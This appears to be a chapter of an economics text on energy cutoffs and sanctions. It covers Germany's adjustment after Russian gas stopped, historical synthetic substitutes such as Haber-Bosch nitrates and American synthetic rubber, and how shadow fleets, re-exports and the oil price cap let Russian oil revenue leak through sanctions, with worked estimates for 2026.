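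Russia's formal demand was payment in rubles. Moll and colleagues think it also wanted to divide European governments, since it cut off some countries while offering Germany gas through a second, unused pipeline. The threat of a cutoff probably gained Russia more than the cutoff did. For months, the German government refused to ban Russian gas, and many people thought that fear of losing it also made Germany slower to help Ukraine. Fear of a wider war slowed Germany too, so no one can say how much of the delay was due to gas. But once the gas had stopped, Germany had little gas supply left to protect by holding back, and in January 2023 it agreed to send Ukraine battle tanks.

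### Germany's forecasts

Germany got 55 percent of its gas from Russia before the war and had no terminal for liquefied natural gas (LNG), which exporters cool and ship by sea. Less than two weeks after the invasion, *What if?* (Bachmann, Baqaee and colleagues, 2022) forecast what an immediate stop to Russian energy imports would cost. It assumed that new imports could replace only 5 percent of German gas consumption and that power stations could free up nearly 20 percent more by switching to other fuels. All other users would face a shortfall of 30 percent.

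In their detailed model of trade between industries and countries, the loss was 0.2 to 0.3 percent of GDP. A simpler calculation, with a low elasticity of 0.1, gave a loss of 2.2 percent, or up to €1,000 per person. They gave a range of 0.5 to 3 percent, partly to allow for effects they had left out, such as a fall in consumer spending that causes further job losses.

Industry leaders expected far worse. Martin Brudermüller, head of the chemicals company BASF, asked, "Do we knowingly want to destroy our entire economy?" They feared that a gas shortage would cut the production of glass, then of bottles, then of medicines. Studies paid for by trade unions and business groups forecast losses of 6 to 12 percent of GDP. Chancellor Olaf Scholz said on television that it was irresponsible to rely on mathematical models that didn't work.

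The companies' own plans were less bleak. By July, BASF was telling investors that its largest site could keep running on half its usual gas. It also cut its German production of ammonia, which takes a lot of gas to make, and got ammonia from plants abroad instead. In a comment published with the paper by Moll and colleagues, the economist Tarek Hassan counted the risks that 190 German companies mentioned on calls with investors. In the third quarter of 2022, 2.2 percent of those mentions were about gas supply and 7.7 percent were about inflation.

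### How Germany adjusted

Germany's GDP grew by nearly 2 percent in 2022 as a whole, but it fell by 0.4 percent in the last quarter and then stagnated. These figures can't be compared directly with the forecasts, because the forecasts estimated losses relative to a Germany that still had Russian gas. But a 12 percent loss would imply that the economy would have grown implausibly fast with that gas. A loss of 1 to 3 percent is consistent with the figures, although they don't show the exact amount.

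Moll and Schularick had helped write the 2022 forecast, so in the later paper they were partly evaluating their own work. But their account of where the gas came from rests on public data that others can check. From July 2022 to March 2023, compared with the same months of the previous three years, Germany lost Russian gas equal to 41 percent of its earlier consumption. Extra imports from other countries equaled 33 percent of that consumption. Norway supplied about half of these imports, and most of the rest was LNG, largely through terminals in neighboring countries. Germany also used 20 percent less gas, which allowed it to add to storage. Industry cut its use by 26 percent, and households and small businesses by 17 percent.

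The forecast was therefore about right overall but wrong about the details. New imports were far larger than Bachmann and colleagues had assumed. Power stations saved almost no gas, because French nuclear plants were out of service and a drought had reduced hydropower. If imports had been as small as they assumed, the lack of savings in the power sector would have left a much deeper shortage. Substitution within Germany clearly worked, but new imports also replaced part of the lost gas.

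Moll and colleagues estimate that mild weather accounted for less than 13 percent of the gas that Germans saved in 2022. Output in the most energy-intensive industries fell by close to 20 percent, but the losses didn't cascade through other industries, which declined only slightly. About 300 products account for some 90 percent of German industry's gas use, and most of these are widely traded, so manufacturers could buy them abroad.

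It is less certain whether Germany could have managed an earlier cutoff. It received about 100 terawatt-hours of Russian gas from April to August 2022 and ended the winter with about 160 in storage. Moll and colleagues conclude that it could have done without Russian gas from April 1 and still ended the winter with its storage a quarter full. That calculation keeps consumption and other imports unchanged. An earlier cutoff would also have made European buyers compete for LNG sooner, so the gas might have lasted but at a higher price.

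### The costs that GDP leaves out

European gas prices briefly passed €300 per megawatt-hour in August 2022, more than 15 times their level at the start of 2021. When a country pays more for imports, its people become poorer even if its factories produce as much as before, and real GDP doesn't measure that loss. Gas rose from about 1 percent of German national spending to about 4 percent at the peak. Europe also got much of its extra LNG by outbidding other buyers, so some of the shortage moved to countries outside the dispute.

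The German government authorized up to €200 billion to help customers with the cost of gas and nationalized Uniper, the country's largest importer of Russian gas. Adding all of this to the cost of the gas would be double counting, since a subsidy mostly moves the burden from customers to taxpayers. But a government with less money or weaker credit might not have been able to borrow so much.

The design of the subsidy also affected how much gas people saved. In an example from Moll and colleagues, a household normally uses 10,000 kilowatt-hours a year, and the price rises from 5 to 25 cents per kilowatt-hour, which raises its bill from €500 to €2,500. A price cap of 12 cents would reduce the bill to €1,200, but the household would then save only 12 cents for each kilowatt-hour it cut. Germany instead paid a credit based on 80 percent of past use, which would be worth €1,040 to this household.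 The household would keep the whole credit even if it turned down the heating, and would still save the full 25 cents for each kilowatt-hour it cut.

Some of the industrial losses have lasted. The industries whose output fell 20 percent had made up about a sixth of German industrial production, so their decline alone cut the total by roughly 3 percent. The German economy shrank slightly in both 2023 and 2024. Expensive energy was one of several causes, including weak exports and higher interest rates.

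The economist James Hamilton raised a more basic objection to the forecast in another comment on the paper. The simple formula assumes that all workers and machines stay in use, so it rules out an ordinary recession. In past oil shocks, drivers kept buying fuel but spent less on cars and other goods, and the resulting job losses caused much of the economic damage. Hamilton agreed that this effect was limited in Germany in 2022. It could be large for another target or resource, so the formula's result is best treated as a lower estimate.

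Even so, the damage was well short of what coercion would have required. In the earlier test, C was perhaps a few percent of a year's income, and V was the value European governments placed on supporting Ukraine and on their own security. After the broken contracts, those governments also had little reason to trust that a concession would bring the gas back.

### Europe's remaining dependence in 2026

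Russia's share of the EU's pipeline gas fell from 40 percent in 2021 to about 11 percent in 2024, according to EU figures in Novaya Gazeta Europe's *EU approves plan to phase out Russian gas imports by 2028* (2025), and Norway became the largest supplier. Another route closed on January 1, 2025, when Ukraine let its contract to carry Russian gas westward expire, but Russian LNG kept arriving by sea.

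In January 2026 the EU adopted a law to end imports of Russian gas altogether. According to the Brussels Times' *EU takes next step towards ending natural gas imports from Russia*, bans on short-term contracts took effect on April 25 for LNG and June 17 for pipeline gas. Bans on long-term contracts follow on January 1, 2027 for LNG and September 30, 2027 for pipeline gas, with a limited option to extend the pipeline deadline. EconoTimes' *EU Says Russian Gas Phase-Out Will Stand Regardless of Ukraine War* (2026) reports that officials said in October the plan would go ahead however the war in Ukraine ended. The ban reduces Russia's income and removes a source of Russian leverage, but it isn't coercion, because Russia can't end it by making peace.

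This has been a hard year to give up any gas supplier. In a speech on October 6, Commission President Ursula von der Leyen said that European gas prices had risen 140 percent since late February, when the war with Iran began to disrupt supplies from the Gulf. According to her figures, as given in h.ua's *ЄС повністю відмовиться від російського газу до кінця 2027 року* (2026), Russia's share of EU gas imports had fallen from 45 to 12 percent, but Europe spent €7.3 billion on Russian Arctic gas in the first eight months of 2026, more than in all of 2025. That spending has since reached €10.2 billion, according to Euronews' *EU spends €10.2 billion on Russian Arctic gas ahead of import ban* (2026), which also reported that EU ports expected 17 cargoes from Russia's Yamal plant in November, up from 10 in October.

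The formula can roughly estimate how much damage Moscow could still do by cutting off the remaining gas. If Europe lost the last 12 percent overnight and replaced none of it, output would fall by about 0.5 percent, assuming gas makes up 1 percent of costs and the elasticity is 0.05. If high prices have doubled the cost share, the loss would be about 1 percent. The loss could be higher still, because households and factories made their easiest savings in 2022 and would now have to give up more valuable uses.

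## Ask what the target can make for itself: synthetic substitutes

Germany replaced much of its lost Russian gas by buying from other sellers. When no other seller can deliver, the target may still be able to manufacture the material or a substitute. In all the famous cases, chemists had worked out the basic process before the cutoff, and the work that followed was mostly construction. These cases therefore don't prove that necessity produces inventions, although people often cite them as proof.

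| Substitute | Process demonstrated by | Supply cut | Large output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Soda, France | 1791 | 1793 | 1810s |
| Beet sugar, France | 1802 | 1806 | 1810s |
| Nitrates, Germany | 1909 | 1914 | 1915–1918 |
| Oil from coal, Germany | 1920s | 1939 | late 1930s onward |
| Synthetic rubber, United States | 1930s | 1942 | 1944 |
| Oil from coal, South Africa | 1920s | 1970s | 1980s |

Because these are the cases people remember, substitution looks easier than it is. Six questions help predict whether the target will develop a substitute in time.

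1. Does a working process exist, and does the target know how to run it?
2. Does the target have the raw materials?
3. Does it have enough energy?
4. Does it have the engineers and skilled workers to build and operate the plants?
5. Will its stocks last until the plants are producing?
6. Will the state pay for a product that costs more than the import did?

Knowing that something can be made is not enough to answer the first question, as China's struggle to make the most advanced chips shows.

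### Soda and sugar in France

French makers of glass and soap needed soda, and much of it came from the ashes of plants that grew on the Spanish coast. In 1791 Nicolas Leblanc found a way to make soda from salt by treating the salt with sulfuric acid and heating the product with coal and limestone. When war with Spain and Britain interrupted imports two years later, the French government published his method so that other manufacturers could use it. The ingredients were common, and manufacturers used the process for most of the nineteenth century.

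From 1806, the British navy and Napoleon's ban on British trade kept most Caribbean sugar out of France. Factories in Prussia and Russia were already extracting sugar from beets by 1802, although the first Russian one made only about five tons in its first season. By the end of 1811, Jean-Baptiste Quéruel had developed an industrial process at a sugar factory in Passy, near Paris. But beet sugar was still expensive. Mathieu de Dombasle, one of the first French farmers to grow beets for sugar, went bankrupt in 1814 when new tariffs made cane sugar more profitable.

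### Nitrates and food in the First World War

Explosives require nitric acid, which manufacturers before 1914 made mainly from sodium nitrate mined in Chile. Farmers used the same mineral as fertilizer. Chilean nitrate supplied 52 percent of the nitrogen Germany consumed in 1913, according to figures cited in *Nitrogen, Novel High-Pressure Chemistry, and the German War Effort (1900-1918)* (Travis, 2015). The new Haber-Bosch process supplied less than 2 percent.

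In 1909 Fritz Haber and his assistant Robert Le Rossignol showed that they could make ammonia continuously from hydrogen and the nitrogen in air, at about 200 times atmospheric pressure. Carl Bosch and his colleagues at the chemical company BASF then spent four years scaling up the bench-top apparatus to a factory. They ran more than 2,000 tests to find a cheap iron catalyst to replace Haber's osmium, and they redesigned the steel reactor because hydrogen made its walls brittle. The factory, at Oppau, opened in September 1913.

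The British navy cut Germany off from Chilean nitrate after the Battle of the Falkland Islands in December 1914. German forces had found more than 20,000 tons of nitrate at Antwerp, but that was only about ten days' supply at the peacetime rate, when most nitrate went to farming. Ammonia alone could not replace it, because explosives makers needed the ammonia converted to nitric acid. A works in the Ruhr had been doing this since 1908, but on a small scale and with platinum, which came largely from Russia. BASF chemists found an iron-based catalyst for the conversion in July 1914, just before the war.

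With six million marks from the government, BASF expanded ammonia output at its Oppau works, and by May 1915 it was making concentrated nitric acid. Construction of a second ammonia works, at Leuna, began in May 1916, and deliveries started 11 months later. By the end of the war, the two works were producing 650 tons of ammonia a day, up from 20 when Oppau opened. That is about 195,000 tons of nitrogen a year, more than the 116,000 tons that Chile had supplied in 1913.

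Travis points out that for much of the war German munitions depended heavily on a process older than Haber-Bosch, which gets most of the credit. Manufacturers heated calcium carbide in nitrogen to make calcium cyanamide, which they could convert to ammonia. This took a lot of electricity, but the factories already existed, and output grew from about 30,000 tons a year to almost 600,000.

Chemists could do far less about food. Bakers stretched their flour with potatoes and later turnips, and grocers sold "coffee" made from roasted acorns. These substitutes imitated a food's taste or used another crop that people could have eaten anyway. No one had an industrial process for making food from coal and air. Making explosives also took nitrogen that farmers needed, which worsened Germany's wartime hunger.

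### German oil and rubber

Germany had abundant coal but almost no petroleum. From 1910 to 1925, Friedrich Bergius developed hydrogenation, which turns coal into liquid fuel by combining it with hydrogen under high pressure. In 1923 Franz Fischer and Hans Tropsch invented another method, which breaks coal down into gas and then uses a catalyst to turn the gas into liquid. By 1945 German companies had built 12 hydrogenation plants and nine Fischer-Tropsch plants, according to Stranges's *Germany's Synthetic Fuel Industry 1927-45*.

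Most of the expansion took place under the Nazi government, which wanted self-sufficiency and was willing to pay for it. An expert told BIOS, a British body that investigated German industry after the war, that oil cost 24 to 25 pfennigs a kilogram to make by hydrogenation and 32 by Fischer-Tropsch, or 240 to 320 marks a ton. The duty on imported oil had been 129 marks a ton since 1930, according to *Fischer-Tropsch Synthesis, Catalysts and Catalysis, Vol. 163*, so the duty alone equaled about half the cost of the cheaper synthetic fuel.

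In 1943 the two processes supplied about 3.5 million of Germany's 6.2 million tons of oil, according to Petroleum's *Synthetic Fuels in Germany* (1946). The article reports no sign that wartime advances made either process more economical, because the industry had concentrated on producing more. Even so, the United States Strategic Bombing Survey's *Summary Report (European War)* (1945) notes that oil and rubber remained scarce after Germany's conquests had eased most other shortages.

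The chemical company IG Farben, which BASF had helped to form, also made Buna, a synthetic rubber its chemists had developed. Its first large Buna plant was already operating when the war began. In 1941 the company started building another at Auschwitz, using concentration camp prisoners as forced labor. Thousands of them died, and the plant had still made no rubber when the SS evacuated the camp in January 1945.

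The fuel plants had kept Germany fighting despite the blockade, but they could not survive bombing. American and British aircraft began a systematic campaign against oil targets in May 1944. By September they had cut German output of fuel and lubricants by more than 90 percent, according to the Air University History Office's *WWII Allied ‘Oil Plan’ devastates German POL production*. Motorized divisions ran short of gasoline, and the air force cut back pilot training. *The Manufacture of Aviation Gasoline in Germany* explains that nearly all of the country's aviation gasoline came from the hydrogenation plants. These were a dozen large factories, which were easy to find. Home production may be more fragile than imports from many places when the enemy can bomb.

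### Sasol

South Africa's interest in making oil from coal long predated sanctions over apartheid. The mining company Anglovaal bought rights to the Fischer-Tropsch process in 1936, according to *Between ‘Artificial Economics’ and the ‘Discipline of the Market’* (Sparks, 2016). The company asked the government for nearly £15 million and for protection from imported gasoline, but ministers refused. In 1942 even H. J. van Eck, who had worked on the project and by then ran the state's industrial development agency, admitted that stockpiling fuel would be cheaper.

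The state founded its own company, Sasol, in 1950. Cheap coal, mined by poorly paid Black workers, helped at first, but Sparks attributes Sasol's survival mainly to heavy subsidies and state control of the fuel market. Sasol expanded greatly only after the oil shock of 1973 and the Iranian revolution of 1979, when South Africa lost its main oil supplier. Two new plants started up in the early 1980s and eventually produced about 150,000 barrels a day, according to the US energy laboratory NETL.

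In 1984 a former director of South Africa's strategic fuel fund exaggerated in boasting that, thanks to these plants, nobody could blackmail the country any more. Some years later, after sanctions had ended, the country used about 450,000 barrels of liquid fuel a day and made only 195,000 of them from coal and natural gas, according to Oil & Gas Journal's *Synthetic fuels aiding South Africa to advance its world energy role*. The government was also still subsidizing Sasol whenever the price of crude oil fell too low. In August 2026, however, Mining Weekly's *Sasol's wartime windfall revives debate over coal's future* reported that the plants were helping to shield South Africa from the supply shock of the Iran war.

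### A worked example: American rubber

*The World War II US Rubber Famine* (Field 2026) reports that Japan's conquest of Southeast Asia in early 1942 deprived the United States of 97 percent of its natural rubber. Japan had seized the plantations and was not offering to restore the supply in return for a concession, so the case does not test coercion. But the records are good enough to test whether a substitute could arrive in time.

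Most of the six questions had favorable answers for the United States. It chose Buna-S, a synthetic rubber made of about three parts butadiene to one part styrene. Standard Oil of New Jersey had access to the German technology through a patent agreement with IG Farben. The country had plenty of energy and engineers, and it could make butadiene from petroleum or grain alcohol. After Pearl Harbor, the government was also willing to pay, and it spent about $700 million on 51 plants that cost about $2 million a day to run.

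The uncertainty was about timing. Standard Oil's plan was moving forward in November 1940, but Jesse Jones, who controlled federal lending, canceled it three months later to avoid wasting public money. Construction of the butadiene plants had not begun when Japan attacked Pearl Harbor in December 1941.

To judge whether stocks will last, divide the usable stock by monthly use minus monthly imports. Conant, Compton and Baruch (1942), in *Report of the Rubber Survey Committee*, put the stock of natural rubber at 578,000 tons on July 1, 1942. They expected the armed forces and other essential users to need 842,000 tons over the next 18 months, with nothing for tires on private cars, and they expected imports of 53,000 tons. The stock would therefore shrink by about 44,000 tons a month. The result depends heavily on how much people use and how much was in store to begin with:

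| Assumption | Months of stock from July 1942 |
|---|---|
| Essential use only | 13 |
| Essential use only, with 120,000 tons held back as working inventory | 10 |
| Use at the 1941 rate | 9 |
| Essential use only, but starting with the stock of 1939 | 3 |

The plants took longer than that. The first butadiene plant was not complete until April 1943. American output of Buna-S was 3,721 tons in 1942, 182,259 in 1943 and 670,268 in 1944, according to PSLC, an educational site about polymers. Monthly output averaged 15,000 tons in 1943 and 56,000 in 1944, so production did not catch up with essential use until at least 18 months after July 1942. The stock would have lasted 13 of those months. The new plants' output by the end of 1943 was enough for about four more, still leaving the country some 25,000 tons short.

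In fact, about 140,000 tons of natural rubber remained at the end of 1943, mainly because Americans used less than the forecast. Total consumption fell from 781,000 tons in 1941 to 394,000 in 1942, and was only 489,000 in 1943. To make tires last longer, the government set a national speed limit of 35 miles per hour and rationed gasoline, even though gasoline was plentiful. The remaining stock was still too small for everything the military wanted to do. Field argues that the rubber shortage was one of the reasons the Allies could not have invaded France in 1943.

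The choice of process also affected timing. Plants using alcohol were simpler to build and supplied three quarters of the butadiene made by mid-1944. Three of the five petroleum plants, including the largest, did not start until that year. Petroleum was the cheaper raw material in the long run, but the country needed rubber immediately.

Attempts to get more natural rubber did much worse. Congress voted $45 million in March 1942 for a program based largely on guayule, a desert shrub that contains rubber, but guayule takes four years to mature. Farmers wanted to return to more profitable crops, and most of the plants were plowed under before they had yielded much. Officials had hoped to get 120,000 tons of wild rubber from Latin America in 1944 but got 32,800.

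Synthetic rubber also could not fully replace natural rubber. Factories had to blend the two for most uses, which took up to a third more labor, and airplane tires could be made only from natural rubber. By 1944, unusable synthetic rubber was piling up while the natural stock kept shrinking. Officials forecast in 1945 that if the United States had to invade Japan, it would run out of natural rubber the following year. By Field's estimate, building the synthetic plants and running them for two years cost nearly $2.2 billion, while buying and storing the same quantity of natural rubber before the war would have cost about $780 million.

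## Estimate what still gets through: shadow fleets, smuggling and re-export

A target that can't make a substitute may still buy the banned good illegally, and a target cut off from its usual customers may find others. Leakage is the supply or revenue that gets through despite a cutoff. Damage estimates that ignore it will be too high, often by a large factor.

### Why a ban pays for its own evasion

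Suppose oil sells for $100 a barrel on the open market and costs the target $20 to produce and bring to port. The usual buyers then refuse to take it. A more distant buyer will, but wants $10 off for the legal risk, and the longer voyage costs $15 more. The target receives $75 and keeps shipping. If tighter enforcement raises the total cost of evasion from $25 to $45, the target still receives $55, well above its $20 cost. The trade stops only when evasion costs more than $80 a barrel. Below that, enforcement reduces the target's revenue but doesn't stop its exports.

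The same reasoning applies to goods the target buys. A ban raises their price inside the target country, and smuggling continues as long as that price covers the cost of buying the goods abroad and evading the ban. An army that urgently needs a $50 part may pay $500 for it.

When enforcement sidelines some ships, freight rates rise for the rest, and the profits attract more shipowners to the trade. Leakage therefore tends to grow as evaders acquire ships, partners and ways to pay.

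### How goods get through

A shadow fleet consists of tankers that carry sanctioned oil with hidden ownership, doubtful insurance or false signals. Owners hide behind shell companies and switch their ships between countries' flags. The *Russian Shadow Fleet Tracker* (2026), from the KSE Institute, a research center at the Kyiv School of Economics, follows 41 tankers that have carried Russian oil under the flag of Equatorial Guinea since December 2025. Twenty of them had switched from the flags of Cameroon or Sierra Leone, and 12 of the 41 have already changed flags again.

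Some crews turn off the transponder that broadcasts their ship's position, falsify its signal, or transfer oil to another tanker at sea to make the oil's origin harder to trace. Fernández-Villaverde, Li and colleagues (2025) tried to measure this hidden trade worldwide in *Charting the Uncharted*. They searched more than 330 million position records from crude oil tankers for ships that went silent near sanctioned ports or close to another silent ship. An algorithm then grouped the tankers by these signs and by traits such as age, flag and erratic movement. It was not trained on a list of proven offenders, so its labels are probabilities and do not prove that a ship broke sanctions.

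By this method, an average of 555 tankers, about a quarter of the world's crude fleet, were "dark" between 2017 and 2023. They carried 9.3 million metric tons a month from Iran, Syria, Venezuela and Russia, or roughly 2.2 million barrels a day. Fernández-Villaverde and colleagues estimate that this was 7 percent of recorded world crude exports. They also say it was nearly half of seaborne exports, which can't be right, since most traded crude travels by sea. More importantly, they found that when sanctions reduced officially recorded exports, hidden shipments largely made up the difference.

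Goods can also reach a forbidden market through a third country. Refineries in India, Turkey and Brunei that use Russian crude sold €1.6 billion of oil products to sanctioning countries in October 2026, according to *October 2026 — Monthly analysis of Russian fossil fuel exports and sanctions* (Wickenden, 2026), published by the Centre for Research on Energy and Clean Air. That figure is an upper limit on the value of products made from Russian crude, because these refineries can also process other crude.

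Imported goods have reached Russia through its neighbors. After 2022, European exports of cars, machinery and electronics to Kyrgyzstan, Kazakhstan and Armenia rose steeply while direct sales to Russia collapsed. A large percentage rise in exports to a small country can replace very little of the lost trade. If direct sales of a product fall by €100 million and sales to a neighbor triple from €5 million to €15 million, re-export through that neighbor can replace at most a tenth of the lost sales. Smugglers also move advanced AI chips through third countries.

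Payment is often harder to arrange than transport, because most international banks need access to the dollar. Traders can settle in yuan, rubles or other currencies through banks with little American business, but there are fewer of these banks and they charge for the risk.

### Russian oil after 2022

Many European buyers stopped taking Russian oil soon after the invasion of Ukraine in February 2022. The EU's formal embargo on seaborne crude took effect on December 5, 2022, and one on refined products followed two months later. The EU had also planned to bar its companies from shipping Russian oil to other countries or insuring those shipments. American officials feared that this would take so much oil off the market that prices would soar, so the G7 countries agreed on an exception that let Western companies handle Russian crude if the buyer paid no more than $60 a barrel. This price cap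 was meant to keep the oil flowing while reducing what Russia earned from it.

Russia's total crude exports rose from 4.3 million barrels a day in January 2022 to 5.1 million in March 2023, according to *The Impact of the 2022 Oil Embargo and Price Cap* (Kilian, Rapson and Schipper, 2024). The share going to China and India rose from 27 to 79 percent over the same period.

Urals, Russia's main export blend, had sold at the port for about $2 less than Brent, the usual world benchmark, but by March 2023 the discount was $34. Kilian and colleagues attribute about $15 of the $32 increase to the cost of carrying oil to India instead of Europe, and the remaining $17 to India's bargaining power as the only large buyer left for Urals. A model of the world oil market that didn't assume India fully exploited its position gave a similar split. The discount on the blend that Russia sells to China from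 its Pacific coast grew by only $12, because the journey had hardly changed.

Kilian and colleagues attribute nearly all of this to the embargo and almost none to the cap. Urals crude cost about $44 a barrel in March 2023, so the $60 cap did not bind. When the price later rose above $60, Russia used ships that were not subject to the cap, or shippers broke the rules. The official claim that revenue had fallen by about 40 percent also overstated the effect of sanctions, because world oil prices had dropped too. After allowing for this, Kilian and colleagues find that crude revenue was already as much as 36 percent below its expected level in mid-2022, before either formal measure existed. Once the embargo and cap were in force, the average shortfall was only 7 percentage points larger than in November 2022.

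The economist Catherine Wolfram, who helped design the cap at the US Treasury, disagrees. In *Understanding the Price Cap on Russian Oil* (2024), she argues that the cap can lower Russia's price even when oil trades below it. Insurers can't easily see what a buyer paid, so they charge extra in case a cargo breaks the rules. She cites an estimate that this risk premium was $7 to $9 a barrel in April 2024. She also doubts that bargaining power could explain why the discount rose and fell so much after the embargo began.

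Wolfram has a stake in the policy, but her point about risk is sound. Kilian and colleagues are more convincing on early 2023, because they found little sign of higher insurance costs then. The two sides disagree about which measure caused the discount, but neither thinks sanctions removed much Russian oil from the market. That is compatible with *Assessing the Impact of International Sanctions on Russian Oil Exports*, in which Babina, Hilgenstock and colleagues found from Russian customs records that Russia redirected its crude but earned substantially less.

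A cap without leakage would have been far more powerful. In the American Economic Association's *The economics of sanctioning a petrostate* (2026), Wolfram and Lukasz Rachel discuss a model in which a perfectly enforced $60 cap costs Russia as much as losing more than half its oil reserves. Such a cap could even lower world prices. A large producer normally holds back some oil to keep the price up, but it gains nothing by doing so if it can't charge more than $60.

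When a producer can sell some of its oil outside a price cap, it again has a reason to hold oil back. In a tight market, it can refuse to sell under the cap and ship a smaller amount outside it at a much higher price. Tightening a leaky cap therefore hurts the target more but also makes a price spike more likely. According to Wolfram, the shadow fleet's share of Russian oil sales grew from about 20 percent to about two thirds.

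### Sanctions and seizures through 2026

In October 2026 Russia used 285 tankers. KSE Institute classes 184 of them as shadow vessels, 93 percent of which were more than 15 years old. The EU has banned more than 690 ships from its ports and services, according to FleetLeaks' *EU Sanctions Target Russian Refineries, Shadow Fleet* (2026). Yet Wickenden calculates that shadow tankers already under sanctions carried 60 percent of Russia's seaborne oil in October. Another 37 percent went on tankers that companies in the G7 and allied countries owned or insured, so Russia still depends partly on Western services.

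Seizures changed the fleet's operations more quickly. In mid-June the British navy seized the tanker *Smyrtos* in the English Channel, and the authorities set out to prove that it was falsely flying Cameroon's flag. A navy has much more legal freedom to board a ship without a valid flag. According to FleetLeaks' *Russia's Shadow Fleet Evolves Amid Sanctions* (2026), the maritime analysis company Windward found in September that no falsely flagged tanker had loaded Russian oil for two months.

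The ships adopted the Russian flag instead. Wickenden counts 62 Russian-flagged shadow tankers in October, which delivered 47 percent of the fleet's Russian oil, up from 20 tankers and 6 percent a year earlier. These ships no longer hide their link to Russia, but a government that boards one risks a direct confrontation with Moscow. The shadow fleet carried 8 percent more oil than in October 2025, so the seizures led ships to change flags but did not reduce the fleet's trade.

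### Secondary sanctions

A sender can also threaten to penalize companies in third countries that deal with the target. These penalties, called secondary sanctions, make the companies choose between the target's business and the sender's. A refinery that earns $20 million a year from discounted oil may give up that income if buying the oil would cut it off from American banks.

Their strength depends on how much the outsider needs the sender. Iacoviello considers the 2011 and 2012 measures against Iran unusually effective because they blocked payments to Iran's central bank instead of targeting ships. Such measures are harder to evade because a large bank can't easily replace the dollar, while a tanker owner can change a ship's flag in days. Even so, Iran later rebuilt much of its oil trade with China, and this year's naval blockade tested its exports more directly.

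The EU also imposed sanctions on 12 people and 101 organizations on November 16, 2026. According to FleetLeaks' *EU Sanctions Target Russian Energy Revenues, Shadow Fleet* (2026), they include companies in the United Arab Emirates, China, Seychelles and Oman that buy Russian oil products. A small trading company with no European business has little to lose from being listed, and its owners can set up another company. The threat works better on large refiners and banks because they have more to lose, but senders hesitate to sanction them for the same reason.

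### Turning leakage into a number

For a cutoff aimed at a target's exports, the loss has two parts:

revenue lost = volume stopped × price + volume diverted × (discount + extra freight).

In this formula, the price is what the target would have received without the cutoff, and the discount is what the final buyer gets on delivery. Reports often give the discount at the port of loading instead. That discount already includes freight, so adding freight separately counts it twice.

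Prices from early November show how large this mistake can be. According to The Moscow Times' *Russian Oil Discounts Hit 3-Year High as Middle East Supplies Recover* (2026), Urals was offered at Baltic ports for $31 a barrel less than Brent, while Russian crude delivered to India's west coast cost only $2.25 less. Shipping, insurance and middlemen account for most of the $29 difference. The loss is about $31 a barrel, whether measured by the port discount alone or by the delivered discount plus the $29. Adding the $29 to the port discount would count it twice and give $60.

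KSE Institute's *Russia Chartbook* (2026) reports that Russia exported 6.8 million barrels of oil and oil products a day in October, or about 211 million in the month. Russia received an average of $102.70 a barrel, after a discount of $22.30, and earned $21.1 billion. Russian crude sold for about $2 below Brent before the war, so sanctions could explain an estimated $20.30 of the discount.

The volume that sanctions stopped is harder to estimate. Seaborne exports were 6.2 percent lower than a year earlier, a fall of about 0.36 million barrels a day, but Ukrainian drones had also damaged refineries and ports. Tuapse, once Russia's fourth-largest port for oil products, had loaded none since August. The estimates below therefore range from a low case in which sanctions caused none of the fall to a high case in which they caused all of it.

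| October 2026 | Low estimate | High estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Volume stopped × price | 0 | 11 million barrels × $123 = $1.4 billion |
| Volume diverted × discount at port | 211 million barrels × $20.30 = $4.3 billion | $4.3 billion |
| Revenue lost | $4.3 billion | $5.6 billion |
| Share of what Russia would have earned | 17 percent | 21 percent |

An embargo that stopped all the oil would have cost Russia more than $25 billion that month. The calculation applies the average discount to every barrel, including those sold to long-standing customers. Even the low figure may be too high, because the war with Iran disrupted shipping and raised freight rates for reasons unrelated to sanctions on Russia. Some of the freight money also returns to Russia, because Russian managers ran the ships that carried 26 percent of the shadow fleet's oil.

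Changes in world oil prices can easily hide a loss of this size. Russia's oil earnings rose by $3.6 billion between September and October alone, mostly because oil became more expensive. The state budget is an even less reliable guide, because its oil and gas revenue has recently both fallen and risen sharply for reasons other than sanctions. The Insider's *Russia’s oil and gas revenues fall 17% in 2026* (2026) attributes the 17 percent fall over the first nine months of the year to Ukrainian attacks and a stronger ruble. In November, revenue was nearly 45 percent higher than a year before, according to Asharq Al-Awsat's *Russia's Oil and Gas Revenue Jumps 45% in November* (2026).

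### Costly evasion as a result in itself

Baldwin's argument that a cutoff can be worthwhile even if the target never complies also applies to leaky sanctions. A government fighting a war has less to spend on weapons if it loses $4 billion a month. *Quantity restrictions and price discounts on Russian oil* (Wachtmeister, Gars and Spiro, 2022) models both policies and finds that a forced discount generally puts more of the burden on Russia and less on importers than a cut in volume does. Importers as a group even gain, because they pay less for the same oil. On this view, a sender may prefer letting the oil through at a discount to reducing the volume.

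Wolfram also counts the cost of the shadow fleet, which she puts at nearly $8 billion. Kilian and colleagues agree that the cap diverted some Russian money into tankers, but note that Russia's state shipping company controlled only about 30 percent of the shadow fleet, so foreign owners bore much of the expense. The spending on tankers is also largely a one-time cost. Spread over three years at October's rate of 3.6 million barrels a day, $8 billion comes to about $2 a barrel. The continuing discount matters much more, and it depends on buyers still seeing Russian oil as risky.

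Leakage still makes coercion harder because it reduces the harm from refusing, C in the earlier test, to the cost of evasion. Felbermayr and colleagues recall that in 2022 almost all scholars expected sanctions to do serious economic damage but not to get Russia to leave Ukraine. Most supported severe sanctions anyway.

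## Check how far the target has prepared

Smugglers need time to find ships and partners once a cutoff begins. A target that sees the cutoff coming can start preparing earlier by filling storage tanks, signing up new suppliers and building factories. The target must know about a threat to be coerced by it, but that warning also gives it a chance to become less dependent.

Suppose a target would lose 6 by conceding (V + R in the earlier test) and thinks there is a 0.8 chance that the sender would keep its word. If the target would lose 10 from the cutoff, the left side of the test is 0.8 × 10 = 8, which is more than 6, so it concedes. If it gets a year's warning and stockpiles enough to reduce that loss to 7, the left side falls to 5.6 and it resists.

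Some targets are too small or too poor to prepare. In *The Economic Weapon*, the historian Nicholas Mulder argues that sanctions and threats of sanctions restrained Yugoslavia and Greece in the 1920s (discussed in Schaefer, Coates and colleagues, 2022, *Book Forum*). He argues that the same threats pushed Germany, Italy and Japan toward self-sufficiency and conquest in the 1930s.

### Stockpiles, alliances and conquest

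In *Black Gold and Blackmail* (2020), Rosemary Kelanic explains how great powers choose among ways of protecting their oil supply. In her theory, the choice depends on the state's petroleum deficit, which is the gap between what it produces and what it needs for its strategic aims, and on disruptibility, which is how easily an enemy could physically stop its imports. She considers blockade the only real threat to a great power's oil, because a state can easily get around a refusal to sell by buying on the world market.

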